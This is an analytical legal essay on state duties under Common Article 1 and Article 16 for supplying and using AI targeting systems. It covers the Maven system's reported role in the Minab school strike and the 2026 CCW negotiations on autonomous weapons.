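At the first stage, A would look at B's record, intentions and capacity. The ICRC's *Arms transfer decisions* (2007), a guide for licensing officials, groups its indicators under these three headings. One indicator of capacity is whether the equipment matches the user's operational needs and capacities. For this software, A should ask whether B has enough trained analysts to check the recommendations. A has reason to worry even before the first strike if B plans to have two officers approve hundreds of targets a day.

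The guide also helps answer how many bad strikes should trigger a response, which the ICRC's commentaries leave open. The ICRC advises that isolated incidents may not be enough reason to refuse a transfer, but that a discernible pattern, or a recipient's failure to stop violations and prevent more, should cause serious concern. If the supplier still has doubts after further inquiries, the presumption is against the transfer. Software makes it harder to call an incident isolated, because a model may repeat the same error wherever similar data appear. Before dismissing the first bad strike as a one-off, A would have to find its cause.

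Ending all support to B may be the wrong response. Suppose A discovers that the software confuses ambulances with military trucks, and B will keep using the old version if A withdraws. A's obligation to prevent violations is a reason to send a correction, but its obligation not to assist them is a reason to stop all support. The ICRC accepts measures that can realistically offset the risk, so A could send the correction and withhold everything else until B changes its conduct.

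A has a stronger defence under Article 16. Boutin discusses a similar case, in which one state suggests targets and another attacks them without adequate human approval. Boutin argues that the first state becomes responsible once it is aware of the wrongful conduct, for instance because mistakes keep recurring. But A can answer that it lacked the required intent, because it kept sending updates so that B's strikes would be accurate.

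Zigane argues that American aid to Israel meets the conditions of Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, partly because the United States provides it under a policy of facilitating Israel's military operations. That policy does not by itself show an intent to facilitate unlawful operations, so the argument needs more evidence. Article 16 also applies only if the act would be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. An assisting state that is not a party to Additional Protocol I would therefore be responsible for helping to breach customary targeting rules, but not rules found only in the Protocol.

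The Arms Trade Treaty is weakest after a state has authorised a transfer. It only encourages the state to reassess the authorisation when new information arrives, whereas the ICRC holds that the state must stop the transfer if that information indicates a clear or substantial risk.

### Does control over updates make the duty heavier?

The ICRC regards arms suppliers as particularly influential because they can provide or withhold the means of committing violations. A state that sells shells has influence over the next delivery but none over shells it has already delivered. If State A supplies State B with targeting software, A can alter the software after delivery and, if it runs on A's servers, switch it off. A may also see which targets the software proposes, and so learn of a problem before it is publicly reported. Due diligence demands more effort from a state that has more influence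 or knowledge.

But a supplier of military AI can easily have less influence than a supplier of conventional weapons. If B runs its own copy on a closed military network, A sees very little of how B uses it, and the software keeps working for some time without updates. If B can buy a rival product within a month, A gains little influence by threatening to withdraw. The only supplier of shells for B's guns may have far more influence in a war that consumes thousands a day. A private company will often control the software updates, and A's influence then depends on whether a licence or contract lets A give the company orders.

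A therefore has a heavier duty than the seller of shells only if B depends on its continuing support and A can see, or find out, how B uses the software. On the ICRC's reading, A should not be able to avoid the duty by building a product that reports nothing back, since due diligence also covers what a state could foresee. On the narrow reading, A's influence creates no duty, but access to B's targets could still matter under Article 16, because A would struggle to deny knowing about unlawful targets it could see on its own servers.

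### The Maven system and the Minab school

Project Maven began in 2017 as a US military programme to analyse drone footage with machine learning. Its targeting system came under scrutiny after a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Iranian state media reported at least 168 deaths, most of them children. The case concerns the internal duty, because US forces carried out their own targeting.

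Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, human rights reports and interviews, and found that at least one US missile struck the school. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the military's initial investigation also pointed to a US strike, probably caused by an intelligence error. According to KEYT, sources said the US military had relied at least partly on outdated intelligence about a site it believed to be an Iranian naval base. The US government has not directly accepted responsibility.

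In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

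The part AI played is much less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. Both can be true, because a decision-support system recommends and a human decides. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Maven may also have passed on an error that human analysts made years earlier.

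A court looking for a breach would start with the attack. It would be easy to attribute to the state, but Pacholska argues that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not violate the principle of distinction. The argument relies on a 2005 award of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a 2017 English judgment and the official positions of several states, including the United States. There is little case law, and some scholars disagree. If Pacholska is right, it makes no legal difference whether the false information came from AI or from a human lookout, and the court would ask whether the commander did everything feasible to verify the target.

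The most important allegation is therefore that officials ignored repeated warnings to verify outdated intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this to three sources who spoke to CNN, and who also said that the military's target-development platform contained alerts about the outdated intelligence. If the sources are right, the mistake was probably unreasonable. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as itself a failure to take all feasible precautions, but that conclusion requires evidence that officers could have obtained something newer. A court would need the system's logs to see which alerts appeared and who dismissed them. It would also need to know what imagery was available at the time and how long the officers had to check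 it.

Proving a breach of the duty to ensure respect would require older records: the legal reviews and test results for Maven, its known error rates, the rules for updating target data and the training of the people who used it. An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers, which suggests poor supervision more than one officer's mistake. If old data caused the failures, a legal review of the software alone would probably have missed the problem.

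In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. If the Pentagon had no such evidence either, it would have trouble showing that it had tested the system adequately. But a rise in deaths after the military adopted AI does not prove that AI caused it, since the scale of the bombing or the rules for approving strikes may also have changed.

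How the military handled the investigation is also relevant. Associated Press reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, and an official told KEYT that the later delay occurred because the failures needed further examination. The Pentagon had still not published the findings in late October. Common Article 1 does not expressly require publication, but outsiders cannot judge whether the military has corrected the fault without seeing the findings.

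Even full disclosure might not show that the United States breached Common Article 1 as a treaty rule. The Conventions do not give ordinary schools the specific protection they give hospitals, so a finding against the United States would have to rest mainly on customary law.

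## How far have the CCW talks on autonomous weapons taken up the duty?

A new treaty could specify what the general duty in Common Article 1 requires for autonomous weapons. States began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols. The talks cover only autonomous weapons, so a resulting treaty would probably not apply to decision-support systems such as Maven.

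### How the expert group works

The CCW has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Its Group of Governmental Experts replaced earlier informal meetings, started work in 2017 and meets for ten days a year. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in 2023 the parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore draft the contents of a treaty before the parties had agreed to have one.

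The group adopts a text by consensus, which means only if no party objects. A single state can therefore block a whole report, or refuse to accept it unless a sentence is deleted. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the March 2026 session, a Pakistani delegate recalls that late at night in the 2023 talks, with time running out, delegates "ended up deleting almost everything from the report".

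### Who has invoked Common Article 1?

Explicit appeals to Common Article 1 are hard to find in the records of the 2026 sessions, even where they would have been relevant. Switzerland was the state most likely to make one, having proposed a "compliance-based" approach to autonomous weapons in 2016 and supported the external duty at the United Nations in 2022. Yet when the Swiss delegate set out three tests for the draft report in September 2026, none of them mentioned the article. The closest was a requirement that the text preserve existing obligations under IHL. In the same debate, Armenia asked for a provision on the risks of transferring such weapons and of their diversion to others, also without citing Common Article 1.

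The ICRC did not use the argument in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The paper, written for the final session, contains neither "Common Article 1" nor "ensure respect". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, also chose other grounds. In March it defended the draft's accountability clauses by arguing that accountability requires "meaningful human control". On legal reviews, it relied on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Belgium spoke of due diligence in March, but it meant the care that private developers and manufacturers must take, not the care a state owes under the Conventions.

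Part of the explanation may be tactical. The United States, Britain, Canada and Israel have all rejected the external duty, and because the talks work by consensus, a delegation that invoked it would invite an objection to the whole paragraph. Another reason is that delegates have spent most of their time on what a weapon can do and how a human controls it, whereas the external duty is mainly about who receives the weapon and what they do with it.

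Before they began drafting, the states had agreed on some principles that fit the internal duty. The group's earlier work produced eleven guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under the first, IHL applies fully to the development and use of these weapons. Others keep humans responsible throughout a weapon's life, require a responsible chain of command and call for legal reviews in line with each state's obligations.

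Only one principle applies much beyond a state's own forces. Under it, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorist groups acquiring them. That would cover a stolen drone, but it gives little guidance to a government deciding whether to sell drones to an ally with a record of unlawful attacks.

### The rolling text compared with the duty

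From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts called boxes. The words "ensure respect" appear in none of them, but several clauses cover the same ground:

| Clause | Requirement | Closest part of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Box III, para. 4 | Do not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that cannot be used lawfully | Internal duty; part of the negative obligation |
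| Box III, paras. 6–7 | Keep human judgement and control suited to the context; limit targets, duration and area | Internal duty |
| Box IV | Review systems legally, test them, train operators and reduce bias | Internal duty, before any violation |
| Box V, paras. 1–3 | Keep humans accountable; give users guidance, training and interfaces they can understand | Internal duty |
| Box V, para. 4 | Prevent and suppress violations by persons or on territory under the state's jurisdiction | Internal duty, including private persons |
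| Box V, para. 5 | Investigate and act on incidents that may involve violations | Internal duty, after a possible violation |

The fourth paragraph of Box V matches the internal duty most closely. Its requirement that states "must take all appropriate steps" is close to a due diligence standard, and it covers companies and engineers as well as soldiers. The wording probably comes from the CCW's own amended protocol on mines of 1996, which has a very similar clause. That clause also covers territory under a state's "control", a word the rolling text does not include. This could matter in occupied territory, where the ICRC's internal duty applies but a government may deny having jurisdiction.

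Box IV also helps to answer a question that Roscini left open, which is how much an AI system must change before lawyers review it again. Under Box IV, states should conduct a new review when a modification has a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. A supplier could then fix a display fault without a new review, but retraining the part that recognises vehicles would call for one. However, all of Box IV is framed as what states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots wanted that phrase removed so that the box could become the basis for binding rules.

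On transfers, the text falls well short of the ICRC's reading of Common Article 1. Box III bars a state from transferring a system that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, except in small quantities for training and for developing countermeasures. This rule concerns only the weapon, so a system that reliably recognises tanks passes regardless of the customer. On the ICRC's reading, the exporter must also ask whether the particular customer is likely to use the system to violate the Conventions.

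The amended protocol on mines gave the negotiators a model for a broader clause. Under it, a state that transfers mines must ensure that both it and the recipient comply with IHL in the transfer, and may transfer them only to states and their authorised agencies. The United States is a party. Even this protocol does not require a full assessment of how the recipient will behave, but it shows that CCW parties have accepted rules about recipients before.

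### What survived in the 2026 report

The chair turned the rolling text into a draft report, which he circulated on 7 July. In a working paper, the ICRC called the draft's elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty and urged states to preserve them. By then the draft no longer included one safeguard from December, which restricted autonomous weapons to military objects. But it had a new requirement that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable.

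The chair removed the transfer clause on 3 September, the day before the group finished. He explained that some delegations, which he did not name, would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He suggested that future negotiations might take up the clause. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal.

The deletion may do less harm to Common Article 1 than a weaker clause would have. If every CCW party had agreed that states merely "should" refrain from transferring unlawful weapons, an exporter could have cited that as evidence that no duty exists. The deletion leaves existing law unchanged, though it also gives campaigners nothing new to cite against an exporter.

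Washington and Moscow have drawn the blame for other late deletions. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a Washington Post investigation based on three people familiar with the talks and on documents. It found that American and Russian diplomats had pushed through the removal of three safeguards on the last day:

- the requirement that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
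- a reference to ethical considerations
- human review, before a strike, of targets that an AI system had identified

The US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers into a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. According to Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, the main revisions came in the final fifteen hours. Austria later complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

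The American reason was that IHL already governs how states fight. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Washington preferred something closer to guidelines than a binding treaty, and that Russia, India and Turkey supported that position. A senior diplomat said the American line had hardened over the previous six months. A week after the session, at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference, Russia's delegate said that Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

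These reasons for refusing a new treaty do not fully explain why a non-binding text should omit reliability. The better defence is that words such as "predictable" have no settled meaning in IHL, and the chair acknowledged that some delegations thought this of some of the draft's terms. The removal of human review is harder to reconcile with the internal duty, because a state that claims to have taken reasonable care needs some way of catching its system's mistakes.

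The deletions also matter because national rules can change. 谭 reports that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contained provisions similar to some of the deleted ones. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and the government had not published the update by late September.

The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. According to the chair, it still affirms that IHL applies and sets out prohibitions, human judgement and control, and measures on risk reduction, responsibility and accountability. The report also still includes legal reviews. But the chair had amended some of the final paragraphs to reflect states' differing obligations and to avoid interfering in their internal matters. It is unclear from the debate whether the clause on preventing and suppressing violations kept its December wording.

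Turkey left the surviving clauses with little legal weight. Before the adoption, its delegate said that the elements create no new obligations, according to a UN transcript. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, reads "must" in the report as referring only to each state's existing obligations. It also denied that accepting the text meant recognising settled customary law. That limits the report's use against the United States and Israel, because their duty to ensure respect for the targeting rules has to rest largely on custom. Lawyers can still cite the report as evidence of what states consider responsible practice, but they can't easily use it to prove that all states think the law requires that practice.

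In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to start negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) adds in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries wanted the draft a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 states had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

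A clear majority at the conference backed Schialer's proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it changed over the last two days. Objectors first proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". By Thursday evening the text also contained a sentence under which the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Under the text as it stood around two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they had been removed by half past three.

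The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that drafting will continue until 2028 and that the parties left the expert group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The mandate does not rule out a binding protocol, but the group makes recommendations by consensus, so any state that opposed binding rules in November can still block a recommendation for them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report, calls the outcome a collapse. That fairly describes the attempt to start treaty negotiations, but the talks as a whole are continuing.

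The choice between codifying existing law and writing new law affects Common Article 1. An instrument that restated existing duties on transfers would be much more likely to avoid the external duty than to take a position on it, because the United States has rejected that duty and can block consensus.

### New rules or existing law?

The ICRC argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that IHL already prohibits weapons whose effects users cannot limit as the law requires, and that commanders must assess in advance every strike a system might make. It still wants a treaty, because general rules leave states to work out the limits for themselves, and permissive practice could erode the protection those rules give.

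The treaty the ICRC proposes would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. For all others, it would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use, keep them away from civilians and require effective human supervision. In August the ICRC also asked for a rule that these weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that soldiers have borrowed, by contrast, may be a lawful target when someone activates the weapon but a civilian vehicle again by the time the weapon strikes.

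The United States and Russia maintain that existing law is enough, which implies that it already contains the rules on supplying autonomous weapons. The ICRC reads Common Article 1 as containing those rules. The United States rejects that reading, so the main limit it accepts is the general rule against knowing assistance. Russia's position leaves more room for the duty, since Russia has told the CCW that IHL applies fully and is not among the objectors to the external duty in Hill-Cawthorne's survey.

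New rules would reduce the need to rely on Common Article 1 for questions of design and use. If weapons that target people were banned, a court could apply the ban without deciding how much care was reasonable. For transfers, the duty would remain important unless negotiators restored the deleted clause and added a test of the recipient, which the ICRC's August proposals do not include. Common Article 1 would not by itself extend to a new CCW protocol. The protocol would need its own undertaking, as Additional Protocol I has, and would bind only the states that joined it.

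The ICRC argues for a ban partly because a weapon that targets people may attack soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. The First Geneva Convention protects wounded and sick soldiers on land, so any state that fields such a weapon, including the United States, must already take care that its own forces do not use it against them.
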